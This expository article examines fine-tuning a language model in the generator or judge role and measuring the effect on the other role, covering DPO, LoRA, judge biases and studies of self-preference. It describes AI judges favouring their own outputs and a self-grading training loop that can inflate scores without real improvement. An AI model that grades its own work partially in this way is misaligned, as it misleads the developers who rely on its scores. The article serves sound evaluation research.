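# Fine-tuning a language model as generator or judge and testing it in the other role

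## One model as generator and as judge

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. It can write answers, summaries and code, and it can also judge them, because the question of which of two summaries is better is also a text to continue. Developers use models as judges to rank rival systems and to produce the scores used to train newer models. Quite often, the judge is the same model that wrote the text being graded. Researchers have therefore begun to train a model in one role and test whether its performance in the other also changes.

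### Weights and prompts

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Lambert (2026) describes a whole answer as the result of repeating this step in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*.

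The prompt and the weights determine the probabilities. The prompt is all the text in the model's input, and the weights are numbers set during training that stay the same from one request to the next. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token.

A language model can use the same weights to generate a summary of a news article and to judge which of two summaries of that article is better. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had one model generate text, judge it and identify who wrote it, changing only the instructions. "Generator" and "judge" therefore describe the task a model is doing. The model has no separate judging component that a trainer could leave unchanged while training it to write.

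### How training changes the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on much less data than the trillions of tokens used in its initial training. Four methods come up often.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples, each pairing a prompt $x$ with a desired response $y$. It adjusts the weights to make each token of the response more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss it minimises is $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$.

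Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits which weights change during fine-tuning. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze a weight matrix $W_0$ and train two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and adapters of rank 8, this means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The adapted model starts out identical to the original because $B$ starts at zero, and subtracting $BA$ later restores the original.

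Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that somebody preferred, $y_w$, and one that they rejected, $y_l$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one, each relative to a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The method gives every response $y$ a score, $s(y) = \beta \left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$, and minimises

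$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely. No human needs to rate the responses if a program can check them, for example by comparing the final number in a math problem or running tests on code. *Tulu 3* (2024), which named this method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for any other. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, this kind of training needs so little capacity that low-rank LoRA adapters do as well as full fine-tuning.

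Each of these methods can train either role. The target response can be a summary, or it can be the letter "A" in reply to a question about two summaries. A DPO pair can be two essays or two verdicts on the same essay, and a checkable reward can be given for a correct solution or for a correct judgment of someone else's solution. A run is one-role training when all its examples come from the same role, even though both roles use the weights it changes.

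### How a judge gives its verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual formats. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. For mathematics and similar tasks, the prompt may also contain a reference solution. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models compared. Single-answer grading needs fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues expect its scores to fluctuate more than pairwise results if the judge model changes. If scores rise across the board after a judge is fine-tuned, the judge may only have become more lenient.

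The simplest way to get a verdict is to read the judge's written answer, but token probabilities give a finer measure when the researcher can see them. Panickssery and colleagues take the probabilities of the two tokens that name the options and rescale them to add up to one. They then repeat the comparison with the two texts swapped and average the results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge gives summary X a probability of 0.80 when X comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. The average is 0.60, a mild preference for X. In the written verdicts, X wins once and loses once. Zheng and colleagues would count this as a tie, because their cautious rule requires an answer to win in both orders. Now suppose that training raises the 0.40 to 0.48. The average rises to 0.64, but the written verdicts don't change. Probabilities can therefore show small changes that leave the verdicts the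 same, and fine-tuning may produce only small changes.

The same method works for single scores. Panickssery and colleagues ask for a rating from one to five and weight each possible rating by its probability. A judge that puts 5% on a two, 25% on a three, 50% on a four and 20% on a five gives 3.85, whereas its written answer would most likely be four. The method works less well for judges that reason at length before they answer, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by the final token. With those judges, it makes more sense to ask several times and tally the answers.

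### Three biases

Averaging over both orders is meant to correct for position bias, a judge's tendency to choose the first or the second text regardless of content. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 judged an answer by GPT-3.5 better and more detailed than one by the open model Vicuna-13B, but preferred Vicuna-13B's answer when the two were swapped. The strength of this bias varies between judges. In the summary comparisons of *BayesJudge* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no preference for either position, while Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second text. Averaging is of limited use with a judge that biased. If it gives X 0.02 in first place and 0.98 in second, the average is 0.50, which carries almost no information about X.

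Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer texts beyond what their extra content justifies. Zheng and colleagues test for it by taking an answer that contains a list, for example of five items, and adding a reworded copy of the list in front. A judge that prefers the ten-item version shows the bias. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measures the bias with pairs that an unbiased judge should call a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer text minus the share for the shorter one. If a judge picks the longer text in 30 of 50 pairs, picks the shorter in 10 and declares a tie in the other 10, its score is +0.4. A negative score means that the judge favors shorter texts. Soumik also includes pairs in which the shorter text is incomplete, because preferring the longer text is correct there.

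A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own outputs above those of others by more than their quality warrants, for instance when it gives its own summary a five and an equally good summary by another model a four. "Own" means only that the same model produced the text. Panickssery and colleagues explicitly do not attribute any notion of self to the model.

A strong model that scores its own answers highly may be right about them. For this reason, Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, object to the common practice of subtracting the average score a judge gives other models' answers from the average it gives its own. In the raw figures of *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 gives its own work an average of 5.78 and the work of others 4.92, but the study's apparent self-preference disappears once controls are applied. *Are LLM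 Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses a stricter definition. It considers only cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one, and measures how much more often the judge favours that answer than it favours a similarly bad answer from a model of similar ability. If a judge favours its own wrong answers 40 times in 100 and the other model's wrong answers 35 times in 100, its self-preference is the extra five, and the other 35 are ordinary bad judging. Many studies don't measure quality and report only how often a judge chooses its own text, which is weaker evidence of self-preference.

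### Does a change in one role reach the other?

Does training that changes how a model writes also change what it rewards when it grades? And does training a model to grade change how it writes, solves problems or behaves?

Fine-tuning a model in one role could plausibly affect it in the other, since both roles use the same weights. But a judging prompt looks quite different from a writing prompt, so training may produce a change that matters under only one of them. A model's abilities in the two roles can already differ in ordinary use. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary mathematics question that GPT-4 could solve when asked directly but graded wrongly when shown candidate answers. Some separation is even desirable. Rafailov and colleagues want a coding assistant to understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, without reproducing them in its own code.

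DPO's reward score is easy to confuse with a model's verdict as a judge. The subtitle of the paper by Rafailov and colleagues calls the language model "secretly a reward model", and mathematically it is one, since the DPO formula gives a score $s(y)$ for any response. That score changes whenever training changes the model's writing, and it measures how much more probable the response is under the trained model than under the starting model. A judge's verdict is the model's reply to a prompt that asks for an opinion. Training may make a response more probable without making the model rate it any higher when asked, so whether the verdict also changes has to be measured.

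The question matters in practice because developers increasingly use one model both to write responses and to grade them. For tasks that no program can check, the standard method was to train a separate reward model on many human ratings. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a method without that separate model. The network that writes the responses also grades them against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. DeepSeek says this method scores responses robustly and needs only a small set of human annotations. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) already describes a partial version, in which the model's own votes serve as feedback on open-ended questions. *AudioRSI* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason about sound. A copy of the model compares several of the model's reasoning attempts in pairs, and each attempt's average result against the others is added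 to the reward for a correct answer.

In a loop like this, a change in how the model writes can reinforce itself if it also changes how the model judges. Suppose training gives the generator a habit of long, confident answers, and the judge then scores such answers higher. The next round rewards the habit more strongly, and the scores rise whether or not the answers have improved. A developer who watches the scores will take this for progress. Training a model to judge could also change how it writes. Practice at finding errors might help it avoid them, but learning to approve poor work might lead it to produce such work. Grades can also be contaminated when the generator and judge are separate models. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) identifies three relations between a judge and the model that supplied the training data that can have this effect: the two are the same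 model, one inherits from the other, or both belong to one family.

When a system is trained in both roles at once, as DeepSeek's is, the finished network doesn't show which training caused which change. The basic experiment therefore trains a model in only one role. Researchers first measure the model in both roles by having it write answers to a set of prompts and judge a fixed collection of texts. They then fine-tune it on examples from one role, such as summaries in a terse style, with no grading in the data. Finally, they repeat both measurements with the same prompts. A change in the trained role confirms that the fine-tuning worked, and the main result is the change in the other role.

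The texts to be judged must be written before the fine-tuning and reused after it. Otherwise the retrained judge would be grading texts from a retrained generator, and a higher score could come from a change in either the judging or the writing. With LoRA, removing the adapter restores the original model for any tests added later. Fine-tuning on any subject might change the model's judging just as much, so a careful study also trains a second copy of the model on an unrelated task of the same size and format.

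## Training one role and measuring the other

The generator and judge share the same weights, so only the choice of training examples can make fine-tuning specific to one role. Even a LoRA adapter, which is small and removable, acts on every prompt while it is attached.

A training example consists of a prompt, the tokens whose probability the training adjusts, and a signal that sets the direction of the adjustment, such as a target text, a preference or a reward. The example trains the model as a generator if the prompt is a request for an answer, a story or a program, and as a judge if the prompt is a request to compare, score or check finished texts. A run is one-role training when all its prompts are for the same role.

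Some experiments keep the two roles in separate weights by using two networks. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a generator attempts a problem, a verifier comments on the attempt, and the generator revises. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct final answer and updates only the generator. The generator's first attempts, made before any comment, improved by roughly 30% in relative terms, so practice at revising carried over to solving without help. Because the verifier is frozen, its judgments cannot change, and detecting an effect on judging would require prompting the trained generator to check solutions.

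The definition also excludes systems that train both roles. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes two such systems. RL-Tango trains a generator and a verifier together and uses the verifier's verdicts to update the generator, and S2R teaches a generator to check its own work.

### Hard cases

Authorship identification is best treated as a third role, although its format resembles judging. The model sees two summaries and replies with a single digit or letter to indicate which one it wrote. The correct reply depends on where the summaries came from, not on how good they are, and the model's own summary may be the worse one. Training on this task gives the model no practice in writing or rating summaries, so a change in either is an effect on an untrained role. The shared format is still a problem. A model trained on thousands of paired texts,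 each followed by a single digit, may pick up a habit such as favouring the second position and carry it into its quality judgments. For this reason, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng also trained models on control tasks in the same format.

DPO on answers trains the generator, because the loss changes the probability of each answer after an ordinary writing prompt. Each training item holds two answers and a label for the better one, but the model is never given both answers in one prompt and never produces a verdict. The same items could train the judge if a researcher put both answers into the prompt and made the label the target. DPO on pairs of verdicts also trains the judge, and *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* reports verifiers fine-tuned on preference data in much this way. The labels reflect the preferences of whoever chose them. If the model itself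 chose the winners, training will push its writing towards what it already preferred as a judge, so a later match between the two roles will come partly from the labels.

The survey also covers verifiers that learn from synthetic critiques of reasoning steps and final answers. These are judge examples, since the prompt contains a finished solution and asks for an assessment. But a critique can run to several paragraphs, and training on it teaches vocabulary, length and tone along with standards. If the model's essays then become drier and more heavily qualified, it may have learned a standard, or it may only be imitating the style of the critiques. Training a second copy on the same judgments reduced to bare verdicts would help distinguish the two, because verdicts contain no prose to imitate.

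Judges that reason before giving a verdict are the hardest case to classify. *RM-R1* (2025) has the judge solve a reasoning problem itself before it evaluates the candidate answers. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges with reinforcement learning, and the judges learned to write their own reference answers and compare the candidates with them. The judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) also writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. These all count as judge training because the prompt asks for a judgment, but rewarding the right verdict also reinforces the tokens that led up to it, which may include a complete solution.

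A model trained to write a solution before giving its verdict practices solving problems as well as judging. If it later solves more problems when asked directly, the gain may come entirely from that practice in solving. The prompt determines whether a run counts as one-role training, but explaining the result also requires looking at the tokens the run reinforced. A useful comparison is a copy of the model trained to give its verdict immediately, without writing a solution.

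### Judge shift and generator shift

Let $J(m)$ be a judge measure for model $m$, averaged over a fixed collection of frozen texts. It might be the share of comparisons that a certain model's answers win, or the average score on a five-point scale. The judge shift is

$$J(\text{tuned}) - J(\text{base}).$$

The specific effect replaces the base model with the control-trained copy, the one fine-tuned on an unrelated task:

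$$J(\text{tuned}) - J(\text{control-trained}).$$

The specific effect is the tuned model's judge shift minus the control-trained model's judge shift. This subtraction cancels $J(\text{base})$ and removes any effect that fine-tuning has on a judge regardless of subject.

For the generator, let $G(m)$ be the average grade of the texts that $m$ writes for a fixed list of prompts. The generator shift is $G(\text{tuned}) - G(\text{base})$, and its specific effect is $G(\text{tuned}) - G(\text{control-trained})$. Each model has to write new texts, and the same grader has to grade them all. The grader can be a program, a group of people or a separate model, but not the model being trained, because training may have changed how it grades.

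In studies of self-preference, frozen texts may no longer count as the model's "own" after fine-tuning, because the base model wrote them and the fine-tuned model may write quite differently. A researcher can test self-preference on the old texts, on new ones or on both, and the two sets may give different results.

### Crossing judges with texts

Testing both means pairing each version of the judge with each version of the texts. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to write in a new style and then compares its answers with a rival's fixed answers. The numbers below, all invented, give the share of comparisons that the model's answers win.

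| | Text by the base model | Text by the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model as judge | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Tuned model as judge | 0.65 | 0.75 |

A developer who runs the whole system before and after training sees the share rise from 0.55 to 0.75, a total of 0.20. The table splits this rise. Changing only the judge adds 0.10 (from 0.55 to 0.65), and changing only the text adds 0.05 (from 0.55 to 0.60). Together these predict 0.70 for the tuned judge on tuned text. The actual share is 0.75, and the remaining 0.05 is the interaction:

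$$(0.75 - 0.60) - (0.65 - 0.55) = 0.05.$$

The base judge scores the new texts 0.05 higher than the old ones, and the tuned judge scores them 0.10 higher. So the tuned judge gives the model's answers higher scores in general, with a larger increase for the new style. That extra increase could compound in a system that trains on its own grades.

A control judge, fine-tuned on an unrelated task, might give the base texts 0.62. Unrelated fine-tuning alone would then account for 0.07 of the judge's 0.10 shift, leaving only $0.65 - 0.62 = 0.03$ that is specific to the new style. The interaction may shrink in the same way, but the developer would have to show the tuned texts to the control judge as well to find out.

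An effect of 0.03 is small enough that it could be due to chance. If each judge had ruled on its own random sample of 1,000 comparisons, the difference between 0.65 and 0.62 would have a standard error of about 0.02, making it weak evidence of a real effect. With frozen texts, both judges rule on the same comparisons, and only their disagreements affect the difference. If they disagree on 100 comparisons, with 65 going one way and 35 the other, the difference is still 0.03, but its standard error drops to about 0.01.

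A change in self-preference after fine-tuning is hard to attribute unless the tuned judge is also tested on the original model's answers and the original judge on the tuned model's answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as generators on the same collection of chat conversations. Self-preference, corrected for quality, fell from 10.5% to 2.1% in the Llama model and from 2.1% to 1.1% in the Qwen model. But the tuned models appear to have judged newly written answers, so the judges may have become fairer, or the two models' answers may have become so similar that the judges had less reason to prefer their own.

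### A crossed comparison on real models

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, carried out a full swap with a model that repairs software, but they trained it in both roles rather than one. The supervised stage used records of repair attempts and examples that contrast a correct repair with a wrong one. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for correct patches (code changes that fix the reported fault) and for tests that catch incorrect ones. As judge, the model gives its verdict by writing a test that a candidate patch either passes or fails.

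The swap used 270 issues held out of training from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source projects. With the base model in both roles, the system resolved 31.9% of the issues. Using the trained model only as the verifier raised this by 4.6 points to 36.5%, and using it only as the generator raised it by 6.6 points to 38.5%. Using it in both roles raised the figure by 11.1 points to 43.0%, which is 0.1 points less than the sum of the separate gains.

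The 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from −2.6 to 2.4 points. So the combined improvement is roughly the sum of the two separate ones, although an interaction half as large as the verifier's contribution would still fit the data. The swap can't show whether training in one role improved the other, because the model was trained in both.

In a second test from the same study, which comes closer to answering that question, Mohsin and colleagues had several versions of the model judge the same fixed set of labelled patches. They scored each version by averaging the share of correct patches it accepted and the share of incorrect patches it rejected. The base model scored 69.0% and the supervised model 72.5%. Full reinforcement learning raised the score to 83.7%. Another run started from the same supervised model and used the same issues and amount of training, but rewarded the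 model only for writing correct patches. That version scored 76.0%.

Rewarding repairs alone therefore produced 3.5 of the 11.2 points that reinforcement learning added. This suggests that generator training can improve a judge, but the result is confounded because the supervised stage had already taught some verification and the model commonly writes and runs tests while it repairs code. If the repair-only run serves as control training, the specific effect of rewarding good tests is 7.7 points. That control is stricter than usual because repairing code is closely related to judging repairs.

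### What a judge measure captures

The measure in the worked example was preference, the share of comparisons that one side wins. Preference needs no answer key, so researchers can measure it on stories and summaries as easily as on mathematics. Without an answer key, though, the result is ambiguous. A judge may pick a text more often because it now detects real merit, because it favors the layout, or because its choices now depend less on the details of the text.

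*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measures a judge's accuracy on questions with known answers. It keeps only the questions on which exactly one of the two answers is correct and counts how often the judge picks it, since a choice between two correct answers reflects style and two wrong answers leave the judge no correct choice. Across eleven models, accuracy as a judge rose with accuracy as a solver. The correlation was 0.80 on a set of competition mathematics problems (MATH500), 0.71 on multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and 0.90 on short programming tasks (MBPP+). Larger models are generally better at both, so these correlations don't show whether training a model to solve problems makes it a better judge.

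Accuracy also depends on which wrong answers the test set contains. The trained verifier in the study by Mohsin and colleagues rejected 91% of patches with the kinds of fault it was trained on, but 74% of wrong patches from other systems' real attempts. The change from the base model varied much less, at 19 points for the familiar faults and 23 for the real attempts. At least in this case, the change in accuracy on a fixed set of texts may generalise better than the accuracy itself.

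Measuring a judge's sensitivity to a single feature of the text requires edited pairs. A researcher might prepare each answer with and without bullet points, using the same wording, and measure the gap between the two scores. If the base judge gives the bulleted version 0.2 points more and the tuned judge gives it 0.5 more, sensitivity to bullet points has risen by 0.3 points. The average score over all the texts may not have changed, because the tuned judge can lower its scores for plain versions by as much as it raises them for bulleted ones.

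A judge also needs to be able to tell a clearly good answer from a clearly bad one. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) test for this before they measure bias. Two strong models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score every answer out of ten. Each of twenty candidate judges then compares 100 pairs of answers whose scores differ by at least 2.5 points, and passes if it picks the higher-scoring answer at least 80% of the time.

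Llama-3.2-3B's measured self-preference was −0.001, which suggests almost no bias, but it picked the better answer in only 51% of the pairs. It chose its own answer in both orders 0.7% of the time, and other models' answers just as rarely, as a judge would if it chose by position. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking also did little better than chance, at 55% and 51%. Both are capable reasoning models, and the bias test required a single-letter answer, so the format is a more likely cause than an inability to judge.

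Fine-tuning can damage a judge in this way. If a model picks its own texts 65% of the time and training on something else reduces it to guessing, the share falls to 50%, and the training seems to have removed a bias. Gains can mislead too. The median test written by Mohsin and colleagues' model contained no assertions (statements that check a result) before reinforcement learning and eleven afterward. Some of the rise in accuracy probably comes from having a working test at all.

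### Separating bias from deserved wins

Self-preference is the measure that most needs correcting, because the raw rate mixes bias with wins that the model's answers deserve.

Chen, Wang and colleagues put this in a formula. Let $\delta$ be the true difference in quality between the judge's own answer and the rival's, and let $b$ be the judge's bias towards its own. With the same logistic function $\sigma$ as in DPO, the judge picks its own answer with probability $\sigma(\delta + b)$, and an unbiased judge would do so with probability $\sigma(\delta)$. The DBG score, named for the difference between the biased judge and a "gold" judge, is the average gap between the two over all prompts $x$:

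$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big].$$

The true quality of the answers is unknown, so the combined verdicts of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) stand in for it. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time. The combined verdicts favored Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen underrated them by 2.2 points. A comparison with Llama's judgments, which favored Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, would have made Qwen look slightly biased toward itself.

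On 100 comparisons between two Llama models, the gold judges gave the larger one 66% of the wins and human annotators gave it 63%, but the humans and gold judges agreed on only 74% of the individual comparisons. A quirk of the gold judges could easily produce a DBG score of two or three points. It is much less likely to explain the 25.6% that the untuned Llama-3.1-8B reached in one pairing.

The DBG score only partly corrects for answer quality. When the answers are equally good, a bias of $b = 0.2$ raises the rate at which the judge picks its own answer from 50% to 55%. When its own answer is much better ($\delta = 2$), the same bias raises that rate only from 88% to 90%. Training that improves the model's writing can therefore lower the score without reducing the judge's bias.

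Frozen texts prevent this and simplify the arithmetic. The gold verdict on a frozen text is the same before and after training, so it cancels out, and the shift in the DBG score equals the shift in the raw rate. The gold verdict is still needed to interpret the shift. If fine-tuning moved the Qwen judge from 52.3% to 54.5%, its raw self-preference would rise, bringing its judgment into line with the gold standard.

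The DBG score partly reflects the judge's response to style. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both competing models' answers in the same lively style, leaving the content mostly unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 18.7% to 7.2%. Either the judge had been rewarding its own usual style, or the rewriting hid whatever identified the text as its own. The distinction is important for a study that trains a model's style, but this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

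Chen, Wei and colleagues use a more direct method on tasks with known answers. They isolate the cases where the judge's own answer is wrong and the rival's is right, so that every vote for itself is a mistake. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in 55% of all comparisons. Where exactly one answer was correct, about 97% of those choices were right. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Having the judge reason before its verdict reduced these errors.

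*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* shows how these mistaken votes relate to overall bias. Let $A$ be the share of comparisons that the judge's answer deserves to win. Let $d$ be the average probability it gives its own answer in those cases, and $u$ the average probability it gives its own answer when that answer deserves to lose. Then

$$\text{bias} = (1 - A)\,u - A\,(1 - d).$$

The first term is unearned credit, and the second is merit that the judge failed to recognise. With invented values $A = 0.6$, $d = 0.8$ and $u = 0.5$, the judge picks itself 68% of the time and the bias is $0.20 - 0.12 = 0.08$. If $d$ were two thirds, the two terms would cancel and the bias would be zero, but the judge would still give itself just as much unearned credit. Mistakes in both directions can offset each other in the overall bias, so it makes sense to look at $u$ separately.

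But $u$ is also flawed, because a model's wrong answers are mostly to questions it finds hard, and it will judge answers to hard questions badly no matter who wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* therefore subtracts a baseline, which is the probability the judge assigns to a replacement answer that another model wrote and that also lost to the same rival.

Over 37,448 comparisons, this baseline accounted for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, and only 51% of the original findings remained statistically significant. Results varied widely. On MATH500, the figure for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 54.1% to a still substantial 20.0%, though this is based on only 20 questions, and the figure for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 32.9% to −4.7%. On the CNN and Daily Mail news summaries that Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had used, GPT-4 fell from 49.2% to −17.8%, so it favoured other models'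 weaker summaries more than its own. On MMLU's knowledge questions, however, seven of eleven models kept a significant preference for their own wrong answers.

The replacement answer is an imperfect match because two answers can both lose even when one is much worse than the other. Restricting the replacements to answers with the same mistake, or to answers from models of similar overall ability, gave consistent results. For summaries and other open-ended tasks, a language model also has to judge which answer should have lost, so the correction depends on that model's preferences.

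Yang and colleagues compare answers of equal quality, so they can measure self-preference without needing one answer to be worse. Their judges see pairs whose benchmark scores differ by no more than 0.25 points out of ten. Each pair is shown in both orders, and a choice counts only if the judge makes it both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of such pairs. In comparisons between other models' answers, it chose a designated one 43.4% of the time, and its self-preference is the difference, 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.229, a marked preference for other models' answers. Self-preference was significantly above or below zero for seventeen of the twenty models.

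This subtraction corrects for indecision and position bias, but the study's claim that it removes general tastes in style and length seems too strong. When every pair of outside answers enters the baseline twice, with each answer taking a turn as the designated one, the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. A judge that favors long answers and also writes them will therefore still appear to prefer its own.

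These corrections apply to a judge shift as well as to a single model, provided that the researcher measures the baseline before and after training. The invented judge from the earlier example favours its own wrong answers 40 times in 100 and another model's 35 times. After fine-tuning, it favours them 50 and 47 times on the same frozen texts. The judge has become worse at these questions, and the raw rate for its own answers has risen by ten points, but its partiality to those answers has shrunk slightly, from five points to three.

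## Training self-recognition and testing preference for own text

In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues proposed that a judge favours its own text because it recognises the text as its own. To test this, they fine-tuned models to recognise their own summaries and then measured how strongly the models preferred those summaries.

1. Training raises a model's ability to pick out its own text.
2. The model's preference for its own text rises along with that ability.
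3. The influence does not run the other way, from preference or quality to recognition.
4. Fine-tuning as such, whatever the task, does not produce the rise.

If all four hold, recognition is the most likely cause of the preference. Panickssery and colleagues call their results initial evidence and think a full proof would need tools for inspecting a model's inner workings that did not exist at the time.

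The model learns only to reply "1" or "2" to indicate which of two summaries it wrote, so it gets no practice in writing summaries or judging their quality.

### Recognition and preference rise together

The experiment used GPT-3.5, which OpenAI lets customers fine-tune through its servers, and Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta. It drew 1,000 articles from each of two news collections: XSum, whose summaries are single sentences, and CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries are three or four short highlights. Half of the articles supplied training examples, each pairing the model's own summary with one by a human or another model. The other half was used for testing. All the summaries were frozen texts, written before the fine-tuning.

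The two test prompts differ little except in whether they ask the model which summary it wrote or which it prefers. Both require a single-digit answer. The score is the probability the model gives to its own summary, averaged over both orders of the summaries, so 0.5 is chance. The table shows GPT-3.5's scores before training, after recognition training, and after training on three of the control tasks.

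| GPT-3.5 trained on | XSum: recognition | XSum: preference | CNN/DailyMail: recognition | CNN/DailyMail: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Authorship, 500 XSum articles | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Authorship, 500 CNN/DailyMail articles | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Length, CNN/DailyMail | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Vowel count, CNN/DailyMail | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |
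| Readability, CNN/DailyMail | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.617 | 0.629 |

Before this training, GPT-3.5 could hardly tell its own summaries from others'. Training on either XSum or CNN/DailyMail raised its recognition on that collection to about 0.9 or higher, and its preference for its own summaries rose too. The effect also carried over to the other collection, even though the summaries there take a different form. After training on XSum alone, preference on CNN/DailyMail rose from 0.431 to 0.750. Panickssery and colleagues plot recognition against preference for all their models, and the points lie close to a straight line.

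The evidence from Llama 2 is much weaker, so the case that preference rises with recognition rests almost entirely on GPT-3.5. Panickssery and colleagues write that both models passed 90% accuracy, but none of the recognition-trained Llama 2 runs in their detailed results reaches that level. Some of the Llama 2 figures also contradict each other. After training on two XSum examples, they report that the model's average preference for its own CNN/DailyMail summaries was 0.905, but also that its choice flipped with the order of the summaries in 99.7% of pairs. A flipped choice means the probability for the model's own summary was above 0.5 in one order and below 0.5 in the other, so the two cannot average more than 0.75.

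Training also changed how GPT-3.5 rated summaries shown one at a time, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its preference for its own summary is measured as that summary's rating divided by the sum of the ratings for both summaries. Against human summaries from XSum, this share rose from 0.528 to 0.753 after training on XSum. A leftover tendency to answer "1" or "2" cannot explain this increase, because rating its own summary 2 and the other 1 gives a share of only two thirds. Against GPT-4's summaries, the share rose only from 0.496 to 0.527, and GPT-3.5 could also barely recognise its own text in that comparison.

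### Ruling out the reverse direction

The correlation might instead arise because fine-tuning made the model a better writer, so that its summaries won more comparisons on merit and were perhaps also easier to recognise. To test this, Panickssery and colleagues had their evaluators compare summaries from the fine-tuned models with summaries from the original ones. Some runs had damaged the writing so badly that a summary consisted only of the characters "1" and "2". With those excluded, the evaluators gave the fine-tuned models' summaries an average preference of 0.46, slightly below chance. These summaries scored above 0.51 in only 22% of the combinations of evaluator and collection.

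This is a sound answer to a problem that the frozen texts in the main test had mostly ruled out already.

Preference could still cause recognition in another way. A model may identify "its own" text simply by picking the summary it considers better. Training could then raise its recognition score by making it value the features of its own summaries more, so that the one it prefers is more often its own. Comparing summaries written before and after training cannot detect this, because the change would be in how the model judges them.

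### Control models on the same line

To find out what fine-tuning does by itself, Panickssery and colleagues trained the same models on five control tasks in the same two-summary format. Three have correct answers that a program can compute: which summary is longer, which contains more vowels, and which is easier to read by the Flesch-Kincaid formula. The fourth trains the model to always answer "1", and the fifth trains it to answer at random.

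The "always 1" and random controls provide very little information. A model that always answers "1" picks its own summary in one of the two orders, so both its scores must be 0.5. Random answers also average 0.5.

By contrast, training GPT-3.5 on length or vowels, which are unrelated to authorship or quality, greatly changed its answers. After training on either task with CNN/DailyMail articles, it gave its own CNN/DailyMail summaries a probability of less than 0.2, both when asked what it wrote and when asked what it preferred.

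Panickssery and colleagues take the fact that the control-trained models lie on the same line as the others as support for their hypothesis, since preference seems to follow recognition whatever the training was. But a general change that moves both measures would also put the points on that line. A model trained on length may keep choosing the longer summary whatever the prompt. If GPT-3.5's CNN/DailyMail summaries are mostly shorter than their rivals, it will then seldom pick its own, whether the question is about authorship or preference. Longer texts usually have more vowels, so this explanation implies that vowel training should give nearly the same results as length training, which is what happened.

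Recognition training could work the same way. A model that has seen hundreds of pairs in which its own summary was the correct answer may start choosing its own summary whatever it is asked about two summaries. The two scores would then be almost equal, and for the fine-tuned models in the table they differ by at most 0.034.

Panickssery and colleagues note that a cue such as length may be part of how a model recognises its own text, in which case length training acts on recognition directly and is not a confounder. That is a fair point, but a score of 0.17 does not look like weakened recognition, which would have left the model near 0.5. The length-trained model separates its own summaries from the rest very well but names the wrong author, which looks much more like answering a different question.

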